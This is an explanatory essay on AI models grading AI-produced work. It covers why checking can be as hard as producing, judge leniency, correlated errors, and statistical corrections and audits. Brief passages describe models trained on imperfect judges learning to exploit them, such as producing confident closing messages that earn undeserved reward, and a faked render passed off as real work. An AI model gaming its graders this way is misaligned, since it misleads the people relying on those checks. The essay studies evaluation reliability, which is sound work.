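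The reference's coverage probably matters more. The official answer to a fire-safety question contains almost everything needed to grade a reply, so the judge can compare the two, and it errs by requiring too close a match. The Polish reference answers set out twelve points that a good judgment should get right, but they could not list every irrelevant or non-existent provision that a model might cite, so the judge had to find those faults itself and decide how serious they were.

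Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark physics work, including structured questions, essays and plots. They tested the models under several conditions, including with no reference solution, a correct one and a deliberately false one. They concluded that whether AI marking is valid depends strongly on the task.

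Of these studies, only the German one compares judges on human and AI work under the same conditions, and it suggests that AI work is harder to mark, possibly because fluent writing is a less reliable sign of quality in a model's work than in a student's. The Polish committee, for example, found the style of GPT-4.1's written judgment almost indistinguishable from a professional's but gave it no marks for its use of law. If fluency is less reliable in AI work, good results on student essays are weak evidence that an AI judge can grade work produced by AI.

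The quality of the work limits how far a judge can err in each direction. The Polish judgments deserved 25 points on average, so a judge could overmark them by an average of at most 75 points and undermark them by at most 25. Most of the fire-safety answers were correct, so the judge had more chances to reject an answer wrongly than to pass one wrongly. If only 5% had been correct and the judge had kept the same error rates, it would have passed about 7%, so even this strict judge would have slightly overstated success.

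## Why checking work can be as hard as producing it

An AI judge with a complete reference answer only has to compare two texts. Most complex deliverables have no such answer, so the judge has to find the faults itself. For some tasks, checking the work is easier than doing it, but only under a condition that most paid work doesn't meet. Evaluators who use an AI judge without a reference answer usually rely on the common belief that checking is easier.

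### Tasks with a short, complete test

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Factoring large numbers is a more extreme case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Doing so is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

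In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes some tasks that are easier to check than to do and others that are not. Engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

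People can also make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. As Wei points out, an answer key makes it trivial to grade a maths contest, and thorough tests let a computer check code quickly. Somebody must first solve the problems or write the tests. The rubrics and reference answers that evaluators give AI judges also require this kind of advance work.

Sudoku and factoring are easy to check because each has a test that takes far less work than solving the problem and that only correct answers pass. Quick tests of complex work usually let some errors through. *LLM verification* (2025) lists whether code passes a specific test as taking little work to verify, but whether it fulfils a specification as taking a lot. Similarly, a layperson looking at Wei's website can see that the pages load but not that the site leaks passwords.

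### The dispute over a general rule

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces the belief that checking is easier than producing to an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them easier to check than to solve. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth concludes that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which is a much less impressive claim.

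His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since one line that prints a word is enough. But no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts, so checking is impossible in general.

Several replies to the essay object that a client doesn't have to deal with every possible program. The client can send back anything confusing and ask for something simpler, or require a proof with the work. One commenter gives the more practical example of a large number that is the product of two primes. Such a number is easy to make and very hard to recognise, but its maker can prove what it is by providing the two primes.

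Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can never be harder than solving it, because the checker can always solve it again. But a checker who does this has redone the work. Redoing the work also helps only if the task has one right answer. For example, drawing a second floor plan doesn't show whether the original is acceptable.

Others reply from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answers that reviewers and investigators have an easy job only because nobody expects them to catch everything. The other side responds that they don't need to, since a meaningful chance of getting caught is enough to let people delegate work.

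Both sides can be right, because checking work can be easier than doing it and still not be accurate enough to measure success. The Center for AI Safety's judge rejected up to 88% of GPT-5.5's bad freelance projects, but the success rate it reported was still nearly three times too high.

### Why acceptable work has no short proof

A grader needs to find only one serious fault to reject a deliverable, but has to rule out every serious fault before accepting it. In the faked bathroom render, the malformed 3D model was enough to reject the work. If the render had been genuine, no single file would have proved that the design was good, and the grader would have had to check the dimensions, fittings, materials and anything else the client cared about.

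This imbalance tends to make judges pass faulty work. A judge that runs out of time, skill or ideas has often found nothing wrong, and will pass the work if it treats that as a sign of quality. An exception is a judge that mistakes its own difficulties for faults, as UI-TARS-1.5 did when it got lost on working websites.

Some requirements are not in the brief. A client who orders a floor plan probably won't mention that the bathroom door must not hit the toilet, but will reject a plan in which it does. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could be in ways he would notice only after long research. He adds in the discussion that he couldn't write a test for the best fridge because he doesn't fully understand his own long-term values. One commenter reports the opposite, that research into popular products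 mostly reveals clever ideas they had missed, but in either case a buyer who looks only quickly misses much of what matters.

Even when a judge knows what to look for, the evidence may be inside a file it has to open and operate in the right software. Sometimes the evidence isn't in the deliverable at all. Wentworth gives the example of a paper claiming that the protein FoxO plays a certain role in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right.

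Other checks amount to redoing the work. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Checking may even take more skill, because people who produce something can stay within what they understand, while a checker has to handle whatever arrives, as one of Wentworth's commenters observes. An agent can complete a project in whichever program it uses best, so its judge may need to be competent in thirty.

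In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that confirming a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. This is a good reason to have AI judges list specific faults for people to confirm. But the list may be incomplete even if every fault on it is real, so this method makes rejections more trustworthy than acceptances.

### Models that solve better than they check

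*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested whether checking is easier for models than solving, using tasks including multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions. Explicit rubrics improved their accuracy.

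This is a surprisingly poor result for problems with one right answer, because a judge could solve each problem itself and pass the solution only if the answers match. Its verdict would be right whenever its own answer was, so a model that solves 80% of the problems would judge at least 80% of the solutions correctly. A judge that does worse is probably following the given solution and accepting each step because it sounds plausible. GPT-4 seemed to do this in 2023, when it approved wrong answers to maths problems it could solve.

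Solving the problem first can also cause a judge to make mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on more than 4,000 problems. Judges accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder. Case studies suggest this happened partly because some judges worked out their own answer, got it wrong, and rejected the correct one for not matching.

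A judge may also make the same mistake as the solver and therefore accept the wrong answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Stronger models gained little from checking their own work but were more useful for checking work from other model families.

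Lu and colleagues also found that keeping only accepted answers improved accuracy more for sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than for questions about facts. A judge can check a sudoku grid against the rules, but usually can't tell whether a factual answer is right without knowing the fact. Much professional grading depends on knowing facts, such as what a building code requires or what a client in the trade expects.

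### Inability and leniency are different faults

A judge can pass bad work because it can't tell bad from good, or because its standard is too low. If *s* is the share of good work it passes and *f* is the share of bad work it passes, then *s* − *f* measures how well it separates the two. A judge that can't tell them apart has *s* = *f*, however strict it is. Making a judge stricter lowers *f*, but usually lowers *s* as well.

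*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can separate the two. The researchers asked four small open models whether passages were relevant to search queries and compared the verdicts with those of human assessors. On yes-or-no verdicts, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. The paper describes this as a system-wide bias towards high ratings.

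Part of the imbalance has a simpler cause. The published agreement figures imply that people had marked only about 15% of the passages in the 2020 test set as relevant, so the models had far more chances to overrate than to underrate. Dividing the errors by the number of chances gives a different picture:

| Judge | Irrelevant passages accepted (*f*) | Relevant passages accepted (*s*) | Share judged relevant (true: 15%) |
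|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 89% | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 81% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 58% | 27% |

Gemma and Llama separated relevant from irrelevant passages about equally well, with *s* roughly 36 points above *f* for both. Gemma was lenient and accepted more than half of the irrelevant passages. Llama was not lenient, because it wrongly rejected a larger share of the relevant passages than it wrongly accepted of the irrelevant ones. Llama still overstated the share of relevant passages by a factor of nearly two, which shows that a judge can overstate success without being lenient.

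Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the more relevant of two passages, showing each pair in both orders. Leniency can't explain errors here because the models didn't have to decide how good a passage must be to pass. They contradicted themselves when the order changed in 24% to 45% of pairs, but chose the less relevant passage both times in only 4% to 10%. They had mostly failed to notice the difference in relevance. In about three quarters of the contradictory pairs, their confidence was above 95% in both orders, so it was no help in spotting most of these errors.

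In one experiment, researchers inserted the search query itself, such as "do goldfish grow", as a sentence at the start of irrelevant passages. Gemma then gave most of these passages the highest rating, "perfectly relevant", so a stricter bar would not fix these errors. Mistral and Qwen were largely unaffected. These are small models judging short passages, so the error rates don't carry over to strong judges of complex work.

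AI judges can pass flawed work because they are lenient or because they miss the flaw. Some judges of university proofs were lenient: they described a serious flaw and then gave a passing score. Judges that overlooked a swapped citation in a research report either couldn't find it or never tried. Better instructions or a higher threshold might reduce leniency, but a judge that misses a flaw needs better evidence, more skill or more time.

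### Better work has fewer faults to find

A judge can also pass a larger share of bad work as workers improve, even if the judge stays the same, because the bad work that better workers produce has fewer faults to find. Suppose a judge finds each fault with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and rejects the work if it finds at least one. The chance that it passes work with *n* faults is then 0.4ⁿ, which is 2.6% for four faults, 16% for two and 40% for one.

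To see the effect on a success rate, let the number of faults vary at random from one deliverable to the next, with an average of λ (a Poisson distribution). The share with no faults is e^(−λ), which is the true success rate θ. The judge finds 0.6λ faults on average, so it finds none in a share e^(−0.6λ) of the deliverables and passes them. If it never rejects good work, the judged success rate is therefore

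*p* = θ^0.6

| Average number of faults | True success rate | Judged success rate | *f* | Judged ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1% | 6% | 5% | 6.3 |
| 3.0 | 5% | 17% | 12% | 3.3 |
| 1.6 | 20% | 38% | 23% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 66% | 32% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 87% | 37% | 1.1 |

As the worker improves, *f* rises from 5% towards 40%, the rate for work with a single fault. The ratio of judged to true success still falls, because less of the work is bad. The overstatement is largest, at about 19 percentage points, when the true success rate is 28%.

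This model explains only part of the rise in *f* for the Center for AI Safety's judge. When the true success rate rises from the earlier models' 3.3% to GPT-5.5's 6.25%, the model predicts that *f* will rise by about a third, from 10% to 13.5%, but the judge's actual *f* more than tripled. The new models' faults were probably fewer and harder to find, as one would expect if a critic had already removed the obvious ones.

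Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence that *f* rises and that faults become harder to find. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from the weak model Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its *f* rose from 32% to 83%. Harder problems don't explain the change, because the comparison used only problems on which every model had produced a wrong answer. Having fewer faults per answer wouldn't explain it either if the judge still found each fault 60% of the time. Every wrong answer contains at least one fault, so *f* could then never exceed 40%.

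The researchers' case studies suggest why the faults were harder to see. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Part of the rise in this example may also come from similarity between the judge and the stronger solver, which belong to the same family. But the pattern held for nearly all the judges. A stronger judge didn't reliably help. GPT-4o was hardly better than a small Qwen model at improving the strongest solver's results.

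Automated tests show the same trend. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of GPT-4o's. People and AI judges who read a model's explanation don't necessarily get better at spotting errors as models improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found across seven models that larger size and further training made answers more accurate, but the remaining errors were no easier to detect and sometimes harder.

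Judges that give scores can pass more wrong answers from a stronger solver, but resetting the threshold sometimes corrects this. Iyengar examined 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the smaller 8B version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the 70B model, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the stronger solver's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. Resetting the threshold requires answers from the new solver that are already known to be correct, which an evaluator lacks when a new model comes out.

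### What the independence assumption hides

Missing one fault often makes a judge more likely to miss others, but the fault-count model assumes it doesn't. Suppose all the faults are in a CAD file, and the judge opens the file 60% of the time and then finds every fault. Its chance of finding any given fault is 60%, but it passes the work 40% of the time, however many faults the file contains. If misses were independent, a judge with the same 60% chance of finding each fault would pass work with four faults only 2.6% of the time.

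Repeated checks catch fewer errors than they would if judges made mistakes independently. If one judge passes 30% of bad work, five independent judges who must all approve it would pass only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows that some errors are much harder for judges to detect than others. The errors that survive the early checks are mostly of this kind, so later checks remove fewer and fewer of them.

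In a simulation by Han, half of all answers are right, and each check passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks are independent, 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks are wrong. If two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. The simulation uses chosen values, not measurements of real judges.

If some errors are invisible to every judge, no number of checks can remove them. Let *b* be the share of bad work whose faults no judge can see. Even if all good work passes and the judges eventually catch everything else, the share of accepted work that is good can't exceed

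θ / (θ + *b*·(1 − θ))

If the true success rate is 5% and *b* = 10%, the limit is about 34%, so about two thirds of the accepted work would be bad no matter how many judges approved it.

Real judges do tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, and a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors were independent, six or more would have accepted only about 15%. A majority vote of nine randomly chosen judges accepted 53% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the 51% a single judge accepted. On graduate-level science questions, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, the same vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge did.

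Han suggests making the checks less alike by using a different family of models, another source of evidence or a tool. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding about dissimilar models. In the CAD example, one judge that always opens the file would be more useful than any number of judges that look only at the same screenshot.

### Several attempts give a judge more chances to be wrong

So far, each deliverable has had one chance to pass, but in practice an agent can often try a task several times and submit whatever the judge approves. Suppose *f*, the chance that the judge passes a flawed attempt, is 0.12, which is about the minimum for the Center for AI Safety's judge on new models. If an agent makes five flawed attempts and the verdicts are independent, the judge rejects all five with probability 0.88⁵, or 53%, so at least one passes 47% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance that at least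 one passes rises to 72%. If all the attempts contain the same fault and the judge gives them all the same verdict, the chance stays at 12%.

Some attempts will usually be good. Suppose 5% are acceptable and the judge has *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.12. It approves 15.9% of attempts, of which 4.5 points are good work and 11.4 points are bad. The worker stops at the first approval:

| Attempts allowed | Projects with approved work | Approved and good | Approved but bad |
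|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 23% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 28% | 72% |

More attempts help the client, who gets good work on 23% of projects instead of 4.5%. But they don't make the judge's approval more trustworthy, since 72% of approved work is bad in every row. Iyengar proves that, in general, the true success rate levels off at the share of approved attempts that are good. In this example, a worker with unlimited attempts would have a judged success rate of 100% and a true success rate of 28%.

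The table assumes that every project is equally hard. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If its chance had been 27% on every problem, ten attempts would have produced a right answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. When a worker can't do a project at all, extra attempts can only add false acceptances.

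Even when a worker produces a good attempt, the selection method has to find it. Llama 3 8B eventually gave at least one right answer to 98% of the problems, but choosing its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring attempt can work much better or somewhat worse than picking any approved one. That attempt may be the best, or it may be the one the scorer overrates most. Using one scoring system to choose gave a right answer to 86% to 93% of maths problems, compared with about 81% when using AI judges' approvals. On the science questions, the scoring system's choices were right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for attempts approved by a single judge.

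Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that they achieved the best results to date on coding, robotics and medical tasks with finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria. Selecting better among several attempts makes an agent more useful, but the judge's scores still don't measure success, because even the best attempt may be unacceptable.

### When approval ends the work or trains the worker

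When a worker revises its work until a critic approves, its attempts aren't independent. Suppose a deliverable has four faults, the critic finds each with probability 0.6, and the worker repairs every fault the critic finds. The true success rate rises from zero to 13% (0.6⁴), so the critic has helped.

The final judge passes more work when it misses the same faults as the critic. A judge that finds each remaining fault with probability 0.6, independently of the critic, passes 33% of the work, while one that misses exactly the same faults passes 100%. In both cases, only 13% of the work is good. It is therefore reasonable to stop spending money on a task once a critic approves it, but that approval is a poor measure of whether the task is finished.

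Requiring a judge's approval can also lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's analysis, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software issues with a single attempt at each. When an AI judge had to approve each fix before submission, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no others to submit.

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such training with imperfect checkers. If the errors are random and *r* is the reward an attempt deserves, 1 for good work and 0 for bad, the average reward it receives is

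*f* + (*s* − *f*)·*r*

Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so the constant *f* cancels out. The remaining term, *s* − *f*, measures how well a judge separates good work from bad. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can reduce final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed. A judge with an *f* of 0.12 might therefore be usable for training even though it overstates success when good work is rare.

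Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. If a judge rewards confident closing messages, for example, the model will produce them more often, and an initially rare error can become common. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors can stop progress or make performance collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low. They also found that AI judges tend to accept too much, though some reject too much.

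Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training works best on tasks with an objective standard and a fast check that closely tracks quality. The law implies that when the check is incomplete, models will improve fastest on the parts of a job that the judge can see. A model trained on judges' verdicts on bathroom designs might learn to make attractive pictures long before it learns to make plans that fit the room. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an *f* measured before training still applies afterwards, especially if the same judge supplied the rewards.

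## Correcting an AI-graded score with a sample of human grades

An evaluator who knows how often an AI judge makes each kind of error can correct the success rate with simple arithmetic. People have to grade a sample of the same work to measure those error rates. The correction can work well, but using error rates measured on one model's work to correct another model's score can make that score less accurate.

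### Solving the formula for the true rate

Solving the earlier formula, *p* = *s*·θ + *f*·(1 − θ), for the true success rate gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. If a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 passes 14% of the work, the true success rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 5%.

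The values of *s* and *f* come from a calibration set graded by both people and the judge. Suppose people accept 50 pieces and reject 150. If the judge passes 45 of the 50, *s* is 0.9, and if it passes 15 of the 150, *f* is 0.1. When METR divided maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, it was in effect using the formula with *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0.

The estimate becomes unstable as *s* approaches *f*, because dividing by a small number magnifies every measurement error. The table shows three judges grading work with a true success rate of 20%. For each judge, the evaluator has measured *f* 2 percentage points too high.

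| True *s* | True *f* | Judged success rate | Corrected estimate (true: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 26% | 18% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 44% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 46% | −33% |

The third judge passes good work barely more often than bad work, so its verdicts contain almost no information about quality for a formula to recover.

### How many human grades the correction needs

Lee and colleagues combine this correction with a confidence interval. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the estimate is

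√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* − *f*)

Here *n* is the number of pieces that only the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good pieces in the calibration set. Running the judge on more work shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human grades, so they limit precision however much work the judge grades.

The two kinds of human-graded work are not equally useful. According to Lee and colleagues, the interval is shortest when, approximately,

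*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1)·√( *f* / (1 − *s*) )

For the judge that passes 14% of the work, this rule means grading about six bad pieces for every good one. The procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten pieces of each kind to estimate *s* and *f*, then divides the remaining human grades according to the rule. But nobody knows which pieces are good until a person has graded them, so if 5% of the work is good, finding ten good pieces takes about 200 grades.

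Lee and colleagues ran simulations with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, using 1,000 judged pieces and 200 calibration pieces. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals based on the raw judged rate almost never contained it, except near the few values where the judge's errors cancel out. They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models, but the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

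The same amount of human grading might be more useful without the judge. If people grade 100 good and 100 bad pieces to correct the 14% score above, the standard-error formula gives the corrected estimate of 5% a margin of about ±7.5 points. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen pieces and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin would be about ±3 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than human grades alone. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad work, the corrected score is more precise only when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time on both. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human grades alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier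 benchmark.

The correction also extends to grading scales. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale for conference papers, much as AI judges did with student essays. The judge marked about 312 of 1,000 papers "weak accept" when only 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced this to about 265. Correcting a scale requires a larger calibration set, because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge confuses each grade with every other.

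### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require *s* or *f*. It measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as combining a few human labels with many from a possibly biased automatic system.

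Suppose a judge passes 14% of 1,000 pieces. People grade a random 200 of them and accept 6%, while the judge passes 15% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 9 points too high on this sample, so we subtract 9 points from 14% to get an estimate of 5% for all 1,000 pieces. If people grade a random sample of the work being scored, the method is unbiased however bad the judge is.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it by a weight λ:

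human rate in the sample + λ·(judged rate on all the work − judged rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method's estimate of 5%, and setting λ = 0 gives 6%, the estimate from the human grades alone. The best λ is roughly the probability that a passed piece is good minus the probability that a rejected piece is good. For a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 and a true rate of 5%, that is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 5.7%. If the judge is useless, the best λ is zero and only the human grades count, whereas the correction formula divides by almost zero.

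*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the correction formula. The paper also compares the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using only 41 to 49 votes per pair of models for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula, 35 to 44 with basic prediction-powered inference, and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

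Even the best of these intervals was no narrower than one from the human votes alone. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 votes would give a width of about 23 to 26 points. The judges were poor, with *s* − *f* between 0.14 and 0.46, so their grades added little information. Better judges can save some human grading, but *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correcting its bias can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit often applies to the strongest new models, because no better model exists to judge them.

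Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate if the human grades come from different work than the work being scored. Suppose a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 grades work that is 50% good, but the calibration set is only 25% good. The judge is 20 points too generous on the calibration set and only 10 points too generous on the new work. The basic method would subtract 20 points from the judge's score of 60% and estimate 40%, while the formula would correctly give 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, but it works here only because *s* and *f* are the same for both sets of work.

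### The correction fails on the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety's figures show what can happen when *s* and *f* change. On the four earlier models, people accepted 3.3% of the deliverables and the judge passed about 3%. If *s* was 0.9, the good work it passed accounts for the whole 3% (0.9 × 3.3%), which leaves *f* close to zero. Applying these rates to GPT-5.5 gives

(17.9% − 0) / (0.9 − 0) = 19.9%

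The true rate was 6.25%, so the correction moved the score further from the truth. For Opus 4.8, it would raise the judged rate from 18.8% to 20.8%, though people had accepted 8.33%.

A different value of *s* would not help. If we take the 3% as exact, 0.9 is the highest value that fits, because with a higher *s* the good work alone would push the pass rate above 3%. With a lower *s*, *f* must be higher to make up the 3%, and the corrected score rises even more, to about 34% at *s* = 0.5.

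The confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem either. With *s* = 0.9, the standard-error formula gives an interval of roughly 14% to 26%, which is well above the true rate. The formula accounts for chance variation in the samples but assumes that the judge grades the new model's work the same way it graded the old models' work.

The formula gives the right answer when the error rates come from GPT-5.5's own work, but someone has to grade that work to obtain them. If the judge passed 90% of the 15 good deliverables, its *f* on the 225 bad ones was about 13.1%, and (17.9% − 13.1%) / (90% − 13.1%) is 6.25%.

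### Borrowed error rates in a controlled test

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the effect of borrowing error rates on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing which option they had chosen. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy in two subjects, with 95% intervals in brackets.

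| Method | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 33.4% |
| Raw judged score | 69.9% (66–74%) | 72.3% (69–75%) |
| Formula with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% (0–44%) | 35.1% (0–65%) |
| Formula with Gemma's own error rates | 57.5% (0–100%) | 1.9% (0–38%) |
| PPI++ with Gemma's own labels | 80.6% (76–86%) | 37.0% (32–42%) |

In biology, the judge passed 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting with Qwen's rates increased the error from 7 points to 52. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected scores put it 33 points behind.

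The formula worked poorly even with Gemma's own error rates, because *s* − *f* was only 0.09 in biology and 0.14 in law. With the same labels, PPI++ came within 4 points of the true accuracy in both subjects, even though the raw score in law was more than twice the true accuracy.

Checking whether error rates differ between models helps, but borrowing rates can mislead even when the check passes. In maths, the difference between the two models' values of *s* − *f* could have been due to chance. But the formula with borrowed rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate.

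*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this problem "transport failure" and distinguishes it from a change in the tasks, because a judge's errors can change even when the tasks stay the same and only the model answering them is new. The paper proposes testing for it by grading some of the new model's work and checking whether the corrected judge is right on average. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate or stop reporting a success rate.

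A very small test would have been enough to reject *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0 for GPT-5.5. Those rates imply that everything the judge passes is good, but at most 15 of the 43 deliverables it passed were good. Grading five of those 43 at random would have had a more than 99% chance of finding a bad one.

### An audit that takes less than half the work

An evaluator can estimate a new model's success rate from its own work without regrading all of it. The judge has already sorted GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables into 43 that it passed and 197 that it rejected. People regrade all 43, then a random sample of *n* from the 197. If they accept *G* of the 43 and *k* of the sample, the estimated success rate is

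(*G* + 197·*k*/*n*) / 240

This requires no assumption about *s*, *f* or earlier models. It is closely related to PPI++, because Chen and colleagues show that for pass/fail verdicts, the most precise estimate combines the share of good work among passed pieces with the share among rejected ones.

Having people regrade the 43 deliverables that the AI judge accepted removes most of the overstatement. People accepted only 15 of all 240 deliverables, so the success rate would fall from 17.9% to at most 6.25%. With three graders spending 11.4 minutes each on a deliverable, as in the Remote Labor Index, this would take about 25 hours of grader time.

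The sample of rejected work is needed to estimate how many successes the judge missed. The Center doesn't report this number, so suppose the judge passed 12 of the 15 good deliverables and rejected 3. With a sample of 60 rejected deliverables, these are the possible results:

| Good deliverables found in the sample of 60 | Chance of this result | Estimated success rate (true: 6.25%) | 95% interval |
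|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5.0% | 5.0–8.8% |
| 1 | 45% | 6.4% | 5.4–11.3% |
| 2 | 19% | 7.7% | 5.8–13.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 9.1% | 6.3–15.0% |

All four intervals contain the true rate and exclude the judged rate of 17.9%. The audit covers 103 deliverables and takes about 59 hours, compared with 137 for the full set. Its standard error is

(197/240)·√[ *w*(1 − *w*)/*n* · (197 − *n*)/196 ]

where *w* is the share of rejected work that is good. Here it comes to 1.1 percentage points. The 43 passed deliverables add nothing to it because people have graded them all. A random sample of 103 from the full 240, ignoring the judge, would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and matching the audit would take about 162 deliverables.

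The audit is only this efficient if the judge passes most of the good deliverables. If it had passed just 5 of the 15, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 1.9 points, slightly worse than without the judge.

A larger sample lets the audit rule out more missed successes. If people find no good work in a sample of 30 rejected deliverables, the whole rejected group could still contain up to 21 good ones, by the same 95% intervals. That limit drops to 9 if they find none in a sample of 60, and to 5 if they find none in a sample of 100.

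### Using the judge's scores to choose the sample

Many AI judges give a score as well as a verdict, and an evaluator can use the scores to choose a better sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend dividing the work into groups with similar scores and having humans grade a random sample of each group, using the same share every time. The estimate is the average of the groups' mean human grades, weighted by group size. The scores are used only to make sure that the sample includes weak, middling and strong work in the right proportions.

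This simple design provided most of the available benefit. On human preference data, sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them. With ten score groups in place, adding the best fixed linear correction based on the scores reduced the error by only 1% to 5%.

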